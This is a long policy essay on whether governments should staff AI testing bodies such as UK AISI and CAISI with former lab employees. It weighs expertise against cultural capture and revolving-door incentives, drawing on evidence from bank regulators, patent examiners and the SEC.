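The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, particularly those used only internally. Hiring a former employee does not solve this. They may remember what data an old model was trained on, but they cannot know what went into one built after they left, and they may still be bound to keep details of the old one confidential.

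Skilled testers can make up for some missing access. UK AISI's testers did not want to type classified information into models running on company computers. Irving told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can design advanced experiments for a harmless virus can also design them for a dangerous one. METR says that when testers try hard to draw out a model's abilities, it is harder for a company to make the model fail a test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

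However, testers who can only exchange messages with a model cannot inspect its training data or read the company's internal records. Irving said that greater confidence that a dangerous behaviour was absent would take far more resources, and he thought that some of the necessary experiments could only be done at the labs, given the access available at the time. Even if a company handed over its weights and records, officials would learn little without somebody who could interpret them. Lab alumni make access more useful, so the argument for hiring them also supports getting more access.

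### Buying the skill at arm's length

Supporters of hiring argue that a government needs its own experts even if it pays an outside organisation to do the testing, because officials without the skill to judge a test cannot judge the contractor running it. In the invented example, an office that had commissioned the unskilled team's report would have received a score of 30 per cent and had no reason to doubt it.

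The tests also need constant work. In the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, staff said that building their test suites took thousands of hours, and they expected to update their findings as models grew more powerful. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that technical experts "in the heart of government" might be hugely valuable for assessing AI agents in particular. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* goes further, arguing that governments can assess and govern frontier AI effectively only if they build and keep deep technical capability in-house.

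Britain's early record suggests that a government can get help from people with lab experience without making them officials. From the beginning, the Frontier AI Taskforce worked with outside organisations, including the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' side of the project, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a coding model, while at OpenAI. By its second progress report, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Its successor, the AI Safety Institute, limited its first tests to areas where it had in-house capability or could find a partner that did.

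These partners worked alongside a growing team of government researchers. Their example suggests that a government can buy a good deal of testing as long as it employs enough experts to choose the tests, repeat some of them and challenge the results. It does not show that Britain could have managed with contractors alone. The example therefore supports hiring a core of skilled staff, not all of whom would need to come from a lab.

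### Whether they will use it for the public

Irving gives the fullest account of why someone would make the move. He had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* argues that progress on safety is too slow compared with progress in AI. Irving writes that every existing technical approach still has important milestones to reach before anyone can confidently rely on it. Researchers therefore need time, but market forces push companies to put speed before caution, even though most of their staff and leaders mean well. He believes governments can help companies coordinate on safer choices, but must understand the risks to do so.

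Irving also thought he would achieve more in government. All safety work was short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He also had a personal reason. Safety work inside a lab can speed up AI development, and although he thought the benefits often outweighed this risk, he was uneasy living with the trade-off every day.

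Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023. She told the journalist Billy Perrigo that decisions about AI systems should be made by a public-interest body outside the organisations that develop them. Hogarth told The New York Times that selling his Anthropic stake was an "expensive" choice but the right one.

The pay these people gave up is better evidence of their motives than their own statements. Irving's essay, for instance, is on the institute's website and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. People who accept much lower pay to leave a lab are probably less attached to its commercial aims than the colleagues who stay. This reasoning does not apply to an investor who keeps shares in AI companies, or to a secondee whose employer expects him back.

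Good motives may not be enough, because the job pulls testers towards the companies. Explaining why the AI Security Institute wanted to stay on good terms with the labs, Irving told TIME that "it is hard to avoid that kind of relationship" under a purely voluntary system. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives this work two purposes, which are to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. The public usually benefits from both, since a repaired safeguard protects everyone. But they conflict when a finding would embarrass a company or delay a release, and the company could respond by withholding its next model from the institute.

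An official who wants to serve the public can still misjudge what it needs. Irving clearly recognised the commercial pressure on the labs and left partly because of it. His account cannot show whether he brought other assumptions with him that he had no reason to question.

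## The case that these hires carry industry's assumptions

Critics can argue that these hires carry industry's assumptions without accusing anyone of dishonesty. A researcher can leave a lab because it puts speed before caution, take a large pay cut to join the government, and still share the lab's ideas about which dangers are serious and how much testing is enough.

Kwak used the idea of cultural capture to explain why American bank regulators agreed so often with the banks in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In his account, regulators are more likely to adopt a position, regardless of its merits, if its advocate belongs to a group they identify with, has higher status, or is in their social network.

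*Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, groups the mechanisms differently, under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Outside banking, *Regulatory capture’s third face of power* (Li, 2023) applies a cultural account of capture to the digital trade rules in international agreements.

Kwak's three routes are easiest to see in particular decisions. Suppose a government testing team has six weeks with an unreleased model, and several of its members used to work for the model's developer.

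### Identity and the choice of risks

Suppose a government testing team has time for one more set of tests. It could examine whether a model helps hackers break into hospital networks, or whether it manipulates lonely users over weeks of conversation. The former lab researchers on the team choose hacking, because "safety" at their old company meant dangers of that sort and a different department dealt with the effects on users. They don't intend to favour the company, but it avoids an independent test of a product that may earn it a lot of money.

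Their choice may still be correct, since an attack on hospitals could kill people. But if everyone on the team learned the same division of labour, nobody will argue for the other test. Kwak quotes Lawrence Baxter, another scholar of capture, on a bias in which "different views are not even perceived".

Experiments suggest that group membership affects people more than they might expect. When researchers sort participants into groups at random or by some trivial attribute, they tend to trust members of their own group more and give them more money. Officers training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons. Most of these studies used small games, so they show that the tendency exists but not how much it would affect a professional decision.

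Identity also includes how officials see their job. Kwak compares a regulator who identifies as a steward of efficient markets with one who defends "the little guy" against large corporations. Both want ordinary people to be better off, but the steward will listen more readily to a bank's argument that deregulation makes credit cheaper. Similarly, a tester who sees the job as preventing catastrophes will probably choose different tests from one who sees it as protecting consumers.

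### Status and the weight of an argument

In the third week, the company's head of safety, whose papers everyone on the team has read, says a new monitoring system makes one of the planned tests unnecessary. The team has to decide whether to drop the test.

People defer to status even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment Kwak describes, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also mentions a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs. Status matters most when people find it hard to learn about a subject themselves.

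Bank regulators had difficulty judging the statistical models that banks wanted to use to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rule treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had little practical testing, but famous economists supported them. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had little to go on except the economists' reputations.

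Kwak expects cultural capture to matter more when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to deal with it. This gives some support to hiring lab alumni, because a tester who can take the monitoring system apart does not need to rely on its designer's reputation.

Lab alumni have status inside government. A career official may reasonably defer to a former OpenAI researcher on whether a test works, then keep deferring on how much risk the public should accept, a question that lab experience doesn't specially qualify anyone to answer. One recruit's assumptions could spread through an office this way.

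### Relationships and the time to respond

In the fifth week, the testers break one of the model's safeguards. They normally give the company seven days to respond before telling ministers. The engineer in charge of the safeguard, who used to share an office with one of the testers, rings to ask for three weeks instead.

Kwak points out that people care what others think of them, especially others they see often. In a study of supermarket cashiers, a cashier's productivity depended on how productive the colleagues immediately behind her were, unless their shifts rarely overlapped with hers. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a friendly meeting at the US Treasury, where, according to Kwak, the only material benefit to attendees of such meetings was cookies. Waldman wrote afterward that he felt more sympathy for the officials and so had been "corrupted, a little".

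The tester may have a good reason to grant the extra two weeks, since the engineer may need them to repair the safeguard properly. But ministers won't know about the weakness in the meantime, and it may matter to decisions they make. Kwak cites Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, on regulators' tendency to do "problem solving" with an institution when they should be enforcing the rules. UK AISI and CAISI have no rules to enforce, so this kind of problem-solving is most of what they can do, whoever they employ.

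Companies have the staff to keep meeting officials, so friendships tend to pull officials towards industry, although in principle they could pull just as easily towards consumer groups. In early 2011, while American agencies were writing new financial rules, Gary Gensler, the head of one of them, said that over 90 per cent of some 475 recent meetings were probably with larger institutions or corporations. A testing body is likely to have a similar imbalance, because it has to talk to the labs about every model it tests but can easily go a year without meeting anyone harmed by a chatbot.

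### Evidence from banks and oil platforms

Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up America's new consumer protection bureau for finance. An executive mistook a man in the room for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied, although he worked for a bank regulator. Regulators usually kept a group of employees permanently on site at large institutions, and this man had apparently come to identify with the people around him. Nothing in the story suggests he had ever worked for a bank. If daily contact can have this effect, a government cannot avoid cultural capture just by refusing to hire from industry.

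The American agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling hired from industry. One employee at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all of its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms they now inspected. They had grown up in the same towns as the people they oversaw, and some were lifelong friends. This is good evidence of close ties, but it doesn't show that the inspectors overlooked faults because of them.

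The same agency's offshore energy division chose to concentrate on small, independent developers, partly because it was more familiar with the large energy companies. An AI tester might similarly examine an unfamiliar company's model thoroughly and a former employer's model less closely. Spending more time on the company the tester knows less about could be efficient, but it could also be a mistake that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

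None of these cases measures how much more lenient a former industry employee is than a colleague who has never worked in the industry. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision, because a person's beliefs always have several possible explanations. Announcing his chapter in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". He still thinks governments should guard against cultural capture, since rules that cover only bribery and similar conduct don't address other forms of influence.

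### What AI policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which forms of influence the AI industry uses. In 17 interviews, they showed experts a table of mechanisms, asked them to add any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | 88% |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | 76% |
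| Influence through academia | 10 | 59% |
| Managing information, for instance by withholding it | 9 | 53% |
| Status | 7 | 41% |
| Influence through the media | 7 | 41% |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | 24% |
| Revolving door, group identity and relationship networks | 3 to 6 each | 18–35% each |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | 6% |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | 6% |

The experts mentioned status more than Kwak's other two routes. One described industry figures who dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that "the builders" are not worried about AI because they really understand it. An employee of a European think tank thought some elected officials repeat executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". This status would help a lab veteran in an argument with an academic, regardless of who was right.

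The interviews offer much less support for identity. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry the way Kwak describes in banking. When interviewees mentioned group identity, they mostly meant political parties or, in Europe, national loyalty to local companies.

Some of the experts did not yet consider the revolving door a major issue, while others expected it to become one once regulation began. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s and said that few credible leaders on AI policy had no ties to industry. A former congressional staffer, discussing technical staff in Congress whom companies help to pay, said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because such experts steer politicians away from unworkable rules, or because they change what politicians regard as extreme.

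These figures count the interviews in which a channel came up, so they do not measure how strong its influence was. The sample was not random. It included only two people with government backgrounds, one current and one former congressional staffer, and none of the listed roles was at an oversight body, so no interviewee could describe from current experience how a testing team chooses its tests. The interviews also took place before governments began enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, and when UK AISI was only a few months old. The interviews are a useful record of what informed outsiders suspected in early 2024.

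### Counting capture in news reports

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of influence in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers then independently read the same 100 news articles, recorded the mechanisms they saw in each, and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances, and the largest categories were influence over knowledge and public debate and evasion of the law, which includes disregard for privacy and copyright law.

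Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Eleven of these reports contained no mechanism. The other 25 articles came from a private forum where the researchers had shared articles about regulation and capture, so it is no surprise that all of them contained at least one.

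Only ten of the 249 instances, or 4 per cent, involved the revolving door. Six were in the small forum set and four in the much larger Reuters set. By country, six concerned the United States, three Britain and one France. The definition covers movement in both directions, and the researchers do not say how many people moved each way. The example they name is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. In their summary, Birhane and colleagues describe the revolving door as former policymakers who go on to advise or work for AI companies. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who move from a lab into government. Four of the ten cases did involve officials who held a stake in a company while in office, which is a conflict of material interest.

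A mechanism called "government adopting industry framing" comes closer to cultural capture. It covers officials who repeat the positions industry favours or consider no others, and it often appeared alongside arguments about competitiveness. But a news report can show that a minister complained about "red tape" without showing where the minister got the idea, and many politicians wanted less regulation long before they met anyone from an AI company.

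The coding also required a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Identical lists are hard to achieve with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but total disagreement on a third of the articles shows that the evidence was often unclear. The readers left out the mechanisms they could not agree on.

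Failed lobbying and event sponsorship both count among the 249 instances, so the total does not show how many decisions were captured. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* includes the comment that "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. News coverage is also a limited source for studying lab alumni, because Reuters will report a minister's new job at an AI company but is unlikely to report that a testing team chose one set of tests over another.

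### Safety as a technical subject

Industry's assumptions can also enter government through the way people talk about safety. Dickinson, drawing on Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), lists three features that make AI prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. These features also make governments want to hire from the labs. They explain why the risk is high, but they are not evidence that capture has happened.

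Yew and Judge (2025) focus more on technical language. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), they show that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. In a hypothetical case, a parliament might ask who should pay when an AI system gives someone dangerous medical advice. If its advisers are all testing specialists, they may turn this into a question about how often the system gives bad advice and what error rate is acceptable. A voluntary testing standard then looks like the natural answer, and the discussion no longer addresses who should pay.

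The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to disputing military statistics with the armed forces, who know far more about the figures and can always produce new ones. Another interviewee worried that technical debates shut out groups with a legitimate stake in the outcome.

Lab alumni could ease this problem by producing the government's own figures, so that officials no longer have to argue from the company's. They could also make it worse, because their strength is testing and they may be slow to notice when a dispute is really about who should bear a cost.

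Tran and colleagues' own results suggest that companies do not win such arguments simply by giving officials large amounts of research. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals or requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. The study counted citations and did not measure influence, so companies may still do better through private meetings or through officials who already share their views.

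### Lab alumni as dissenters

Many supporters would say that critics misjudge the kind of person who leaves a lab for government. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, for instance, both had doubts about leaving safety to the companies. People like them know the industry's assumptions well and have rejected some of them.

Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which scholars often cite as an agency industry has not captured. He quotes the legal scholars Rachlinski and Farina, who argue that people who seek work at an environmental agency probably have strong views about protecting the environment. An AI safety institute may similarly attract people who care about safety. But Kwak also notes a rival view that agency staff care less about ideology than about their careers, the quality of their work and professional ethics.

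Wei and colleagues use an anecdote from their interviews to show how widespread industry ties are, but it also helps the supporters. An AI ethics researcher was standing with a small group at a conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence, and asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had, and their time there had evidently not stopped them from criticising corporate power.

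Dissent is usually partial, though. A researcher may leave a lab because it does too little about catastrophic risks, but still agree that those risks are the ones that matter. The researcher may also distrust the lab's executives while trusting its safety team completely. In the hypothetical case of the broken safeguard, the engineer who calls to ask for more time also works on safety, and a tester who left in protest might be especially willing to help a former ally. Some former employees may instead be too harsh on a company they left on bad terms.

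The argument from dissent also depends on why a person left. It fits a researcher who resigned over safety much better than one who just wanted a change, and it does not fit secondees, or investors such as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan.

### The assumptions of everyone else

People from outside the industry have assumptions too. An intelligence officer may see AI mainly as a security problem, and an official from a business ministry may see it mainly as a source of growth. Many academics rely on AI companies for funding or computing power, so they are not necessarily independent of the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, lists other groups with an interest in influencing such a regulator. They include universities, healthcare, financial services, lawyers and media companies, all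 of which AI could threaten economically.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a government without lab alumni would be neutral. But mistakes that favour the labs are harder to correct than mistakes that hurt them. A company has the knowledge and the motive to object if a tester from the intelligence services exaggerates a danger, but it has no reason to complain if a former lab researcher underestimates one, and few people outside the company know enough to notice.

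Governments could also hire from several rival labs, which should reduce favouritism towards any one of them. Wei and colleagues found that companies want different and sometimes opposing policies, and one of their interviewees warned against treating the industry as "monolithic". A former Google engineer has little reason to protect OpenAI and may quickly recognise a weak excuse from the company.

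It would do less to counter beliefs the labs share. Several of the experts feared that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. Former employees of three labs might argue about which company has the best safety policy without asking whether companies should be writing these policies at all.

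## Future lab jobs as an incentive on officials

An official who hopes to work at a lab one day can favour it without sharing any of its assumptions. A tester who came to UK AISI straight from university may want a lab job as much as a colleague who used to have one. But wanting a lab job isn't obviously a reason to be gentle with the labs.

### Three ways to become employable

The usual fear is that officials go easy on a company so that it will hire them later. Economists call this rent-seeking or a quid pro quo, although neither side has to propose a bargain. This fear makes most sense if companies hire former officials for their contacts and influence.

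Companies may instead hire officials for their expertise. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, officials can use their time in government to build either technical knowledge or connections. If knowledge gets them hired, they have a reason to master the rules and enforce them aggressively. Another economist, David Salant, suggested that officials might be tough to show future employers their competence. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls both ideas the "human capital hypothesis".

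Officials might also make the rules complicated, because a company will pay more for someone who understands them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi call this "regulatory schooling" in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). Some other economists use the phrase for toughness in general, but how complicated a rule is doesn't determine how strict it is.

The most likely effect of this incentive may depend on the official's job. A tester who breaks a lab's safeguard shows its security team a skill they need. A political adviser has fewer chances to show technical skill, so a lab is more likely to value the adviser's contacts and knowledge of government. An official who writes rules could benefit if the rules are complex, because a lab that faces 200 pages of testing standards will want to hire someone who helped write them.

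### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose a government tester chooses a level of strictness, *s*, where a higher *s* means harder tests and blunter reports. Let *p(s)* be the chance that a lab later offers the tester a job, and *V* the extra amount the job would pay per year. The tester's expected gain is *p(s)* × *V*. As strictness rises, this gain changes at the rate *p′(s)* × *V*, where *p′(s)* is the rate at which the chance of an offer changes.

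*V* is positive for almost any tester whom a lab would want, so the direction of the incentive depends on the sign of *p′(s)*. The prospect of a lab job encourages leniency if strictness lowers the chance of an offer, and toughness if strictness raises it. If strictness doesn't affect the chance of an offer, even an enormous salary gives the tester no reason to be stricter or more lenient.

Testers also care about doing their jobs properly. Let *s\** be the level of strictness that the tester honestly thinks is right, and suppose that departing from it has a cost, in conscience or professional risk, of (*k*/2)(*s* − *s\**)². Where the tester's gain minus this cost is greatest,

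*s* = *s\** + *p′(s)V*/*k*.

The tester therefore strays further from honest judgement when the pay gap is large and when *k* is small, for instance because nobody checks the work.

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year. If a lab would pay an official at that ceiling £1 million (an invented figure), *V* is £855,000 before tax. One percentage point of added chance of getting the lab job is worth 0.01 × £855,000, or £8,550 a year, about 6 per cent of the official's salary. Over four years in the lab job, it would come to £34,200.

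The incentive depends on how much a tester's conduct changes the chance of a job offer, not on how high that chance is. An outstanding engineer who has a 90 per cent chance of a lab job whatever the report contains has no financial reason to soften it. A less sought-after colleague who could raise their chance from 5 to 10 per cent by being agreeable has an expected gain of £42,750 a year. A former lab researcher who could easily go back may therefore be under less financial pressure than a career official, unless labs refuse to rehire people who have embarrassed them.

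Competition between labs can also reverse the incentive. Suppose three labs might hire the same tester, and at most one will make an offer. The table gives invented changes in the chance of an offer, in percentage points.

| The tester's decision | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total | Worth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports a serious flaw in Lab A's model | −3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +£8,550 |
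| Proposes an expensive test for every lab | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 | −£51,300 |

Rivalry between labs could protect an official who hopes for a lab job and reports honestly on one company's model. That company may resent the report, but its rivals may notice the good work and still want to hire the official. Rivalry would not help an official who backs a rule that every lab opposes, such as a requirement to run an expensive test.

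Testers have to guess how labs will react to criticism, and they act on that guess. If they wrongly believe that labs never hire critics, they may soften their reports without improving their chances of a lab job.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the American patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms where those examiners later worked. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure adjusts for differences in examiners' generosity and in the quality of firms'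 applications.

The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within narrow technical groups, so examiners could not have produced this result by picking easy applications from the firms that later hired them. It is harder to rule out that an examiner liked a firm and for that reason both approved its applications and went to work there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. Those firms were also plausible employers, and the examiner's grant rate for them was 6.2 to 11 per cent higher.

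Two further tests support the same conclusion. The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old college, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed did not.

The favours seem to have made the decisions worse. Patents that examiners had granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

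Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. They also note that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder, an effect their method could not measure. Most of the office's examiners come straight from college, so a rule against hiring from industry would have done little to prevent the favouritism.

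### Officials who turn down pay rises

Most research identifies people who wanted an industry job by looking at who eventually took one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) instead looks for that interest among officials still in government. US federal employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, face extra limits for a year after they leave, including a ban on contacting their old agency to influence it. Officials who may want an industry job later therefore have a reason to keep their pay just below the threshold.

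Many officials kept their salaries below the threshold. In 21.9 million annual payroll records from 2004 to 2021, the economists found an unusual cluster of salaries just under it at 33 of the 166 agencies they could test. They estimate that about half of the staff at those agencies respond to the incentive, and that an employee at the margin gives up about $6,400 a year. The estimate is based on people whose pay came near the threshold, so it is less certain for their junior colleagues. Wirsching finds in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also keep their salaries below a similar limit.

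At the exchange rate used earlier, $6,400 is about £4,800. In the worked example, a one-percentage-point increase in an official's chance of a lab job is worth more than that, so officials act on sums of this size.

Turning down a pay rise does not harm the public, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found signs of leniency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, was exempt from the restriction until 2014. Its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only when the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, then increased their enforcement activity. The 33 agencies also issued fewer rules than the others, but this is weaker evidence because the two groups do different work.

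### Tough lawyers and busy bank regulators

Evidence from an earlier period at the SEC gives some support to the opposite prediction. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 31 per cent had moved to private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive.

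In cases with damages, the lawyers who left for law firms had won more money than their colleagues, but they did not differ on criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference in damages was larger among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of such specialisation had won 28 per cent higher damages, and their cases were somewhat more likely to involve criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. But among lawyers who joined specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington or if the new firm already employed many SEC alumni. Connections may have mattered more for these lawyers.

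The same study also tested whether officials who arrive from the private sector are less tough, a question that bears directly on lab alumni. In 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, deHaan and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with the rest, and found no systematic difference in how tough they were. The sample is small, and law firms are not the companies the SEC regulates, but few studies have tried to measure this.

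All of these cases had already reached court. The New York Times' *Study casts doubt revolving door hurts SEC* quotes Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, who had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before that stage. A lawyer who dropped a case before it reached court would not appear in the data. This may help explain why the two SEC studies disagree, since officials could open fewer cases and then fight hard in those. Cox and Thomas (2019) still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*, several years after the first version of the accounting study.

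deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers who left had been tougher in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether patent examiners favoured one particular firm. The same person can be tough in general and still favour one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention research by Elisabeth Kempf on credit analysts, who gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, although the analysts who made such moves were more accurate than their colleagues overall.

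Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online career histories of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector in periods of strict enforcement. One would expect the opposite if banks rewarded leniency with jobs.

That counts against a simple exchange of favours, but it doesn't show that banks preferred the strictest individuals. When enforcement increases, a bank may need anyone who understands it, even the most lenient regulator. *Exposing the revolving door in executive branch agencies* reports a similar pattern among American companies in general, which appoint more former regulators after the rules that apply to them become more restrictive. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve to some extent" and accept that favours could still occur in individual cases.

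### What carries over to a small testing body

*The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) surveyed the literature and found that conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency. UK AISI and CAISI differ from the agencies above, so the percentages do not apply to them, but some of the mechanisms probably do.

Neither body can fine a company or prosecute its chief executive, so an AI tester can't look tough in the ways the SEC lawyers could, and can impress a future employer mainly by finding flaws. That should make testers work hard at attacking a model, but it gives them less reason to be firm afterwards, when they decide how serious a flaw is, whether to grant the lab three more weeks and what to tell ministers. Firm decisions can hurt a lab badly, and making them takes no rare technical skill. A tester who wants a lab job might therefore be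 excellent at finding weaknesses and too accommodating about reporting them, much like Kempf's credit analysts.

The patent findings seem the most relevant to this second stage. Like an AI tester, a patent examiner gives an expert judgement that few people check, and the firm on the other side knows the examiner's name. But examiners have great individual discretion over a long series of routine files, whereas government AI testers usually work in teams on a few prominent models, so *k* should be higher for the testers. Their position is worse in another respect, because an examiner can choose among many law firms, but there are only a few frontier labs, and a tester who hopes to join one will probably have to evaluate its models first.

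Kalmenovitz and colleagues found the incentive mainly at agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent dealings with well-paid industries. UK AISI and CAISI have little power over companies, but they deal with an industry that pays extremely well. The EU AI Office deals with the same industry and also has broad powers, so it fits the American pattern more closely, although its staff work under different employment rules.

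The bank study is most useful as a warning about losing staff. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was booming, and those with more education left sooner. About 88 per cent of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, against 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. A boom in AI could draw staff away from a testing body in the same way, which would reduce the state's capacity even if no one who left had ever favoured a lab.

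The prospect of a later job outside government also helps governments recruit. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) describes later jobs as a kind of deferred pay for Japanese civil servants, and quotes the head of the British government's legal department as being "all in favor of the so-called revolving door" because it attracts recruits. An engineer may accept £145,000 from UK AISI for two years because they can return to industry afterwards. Cooling-off rules, which restrict what people may do after leaving, could remove some of this benefit.

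### Officials who have joined labs

Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff, runs external affairs at Anthropic. According to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*, the committee that vets such appointments barred both men from lobbying for two years. City AM thinks companies are buying knowledge as well as access, because someone like Booth-Smith knows how the civil service makes AI policy and what worries officials.

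In the United States, Dean Ball was a senior White House AI adviser and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) recounts that he advised the White House for much of 2025, moved to a think tank, and announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) describes him as a vocal critic of the industry and the government. His new team, Strategic Futures, covers the risks of frontier AI and its effects on jobs, and his own work includes OpenAI's internal governance. His appointment shows that a lab will sometimes hire a critic, but criticising the industry in public is different from reporting a flaw in one company's model shortly before its release.

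That June, Thomas Lind, head of policy to the National Cyber Director, was also planning to leave the government, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

Anthropic has recruited several people from the Biden administration. The Daily Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump* names Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy at the White House, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser. Kelly was also CAISI's first director, so her move is more relevant to the problem of testers joining the labs they test. But her background was in economic policy and she led the centre, so her career is a poor guide to where its engineers go.

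The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, keeps a list of such moves. On 3 August 2026 its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to the AI industry. Nine days later the total had passed 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of high-level posts.

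The list is useful for finding names, but the total is easy to misread. The total includes people at chip manufacturers, consultancies, lobbying groups and investment firms as well as frontier labs. Many of the officials named had worked on defence, diplomacy or semiconductor subsidies, and may never have made a decision about testing AI models. The group acknowledges that some career officials may have left because the Trump administration pushed them out. There is also no comparison with the number of senior officials who joined banks, universities or law firms.

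The list also can't show what usually happens to testers, because it covers only senior officials who joined the AI industry. Finding out would require tracking everyone who left the technical teams at UK AISI and CAISI, including those who went to universities, nonprofit evaluators or other parts of government. A few well-known departures to labs would be weak evidence of the usual path if most testers went elsewhere.

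### A later job and an earlier favour

Showing that an official favoured a future employer requires some sign that the prospect of the job affected a particular decision. The later job alone is not enough, as with the telecommunications commissioner who left for Comcast.

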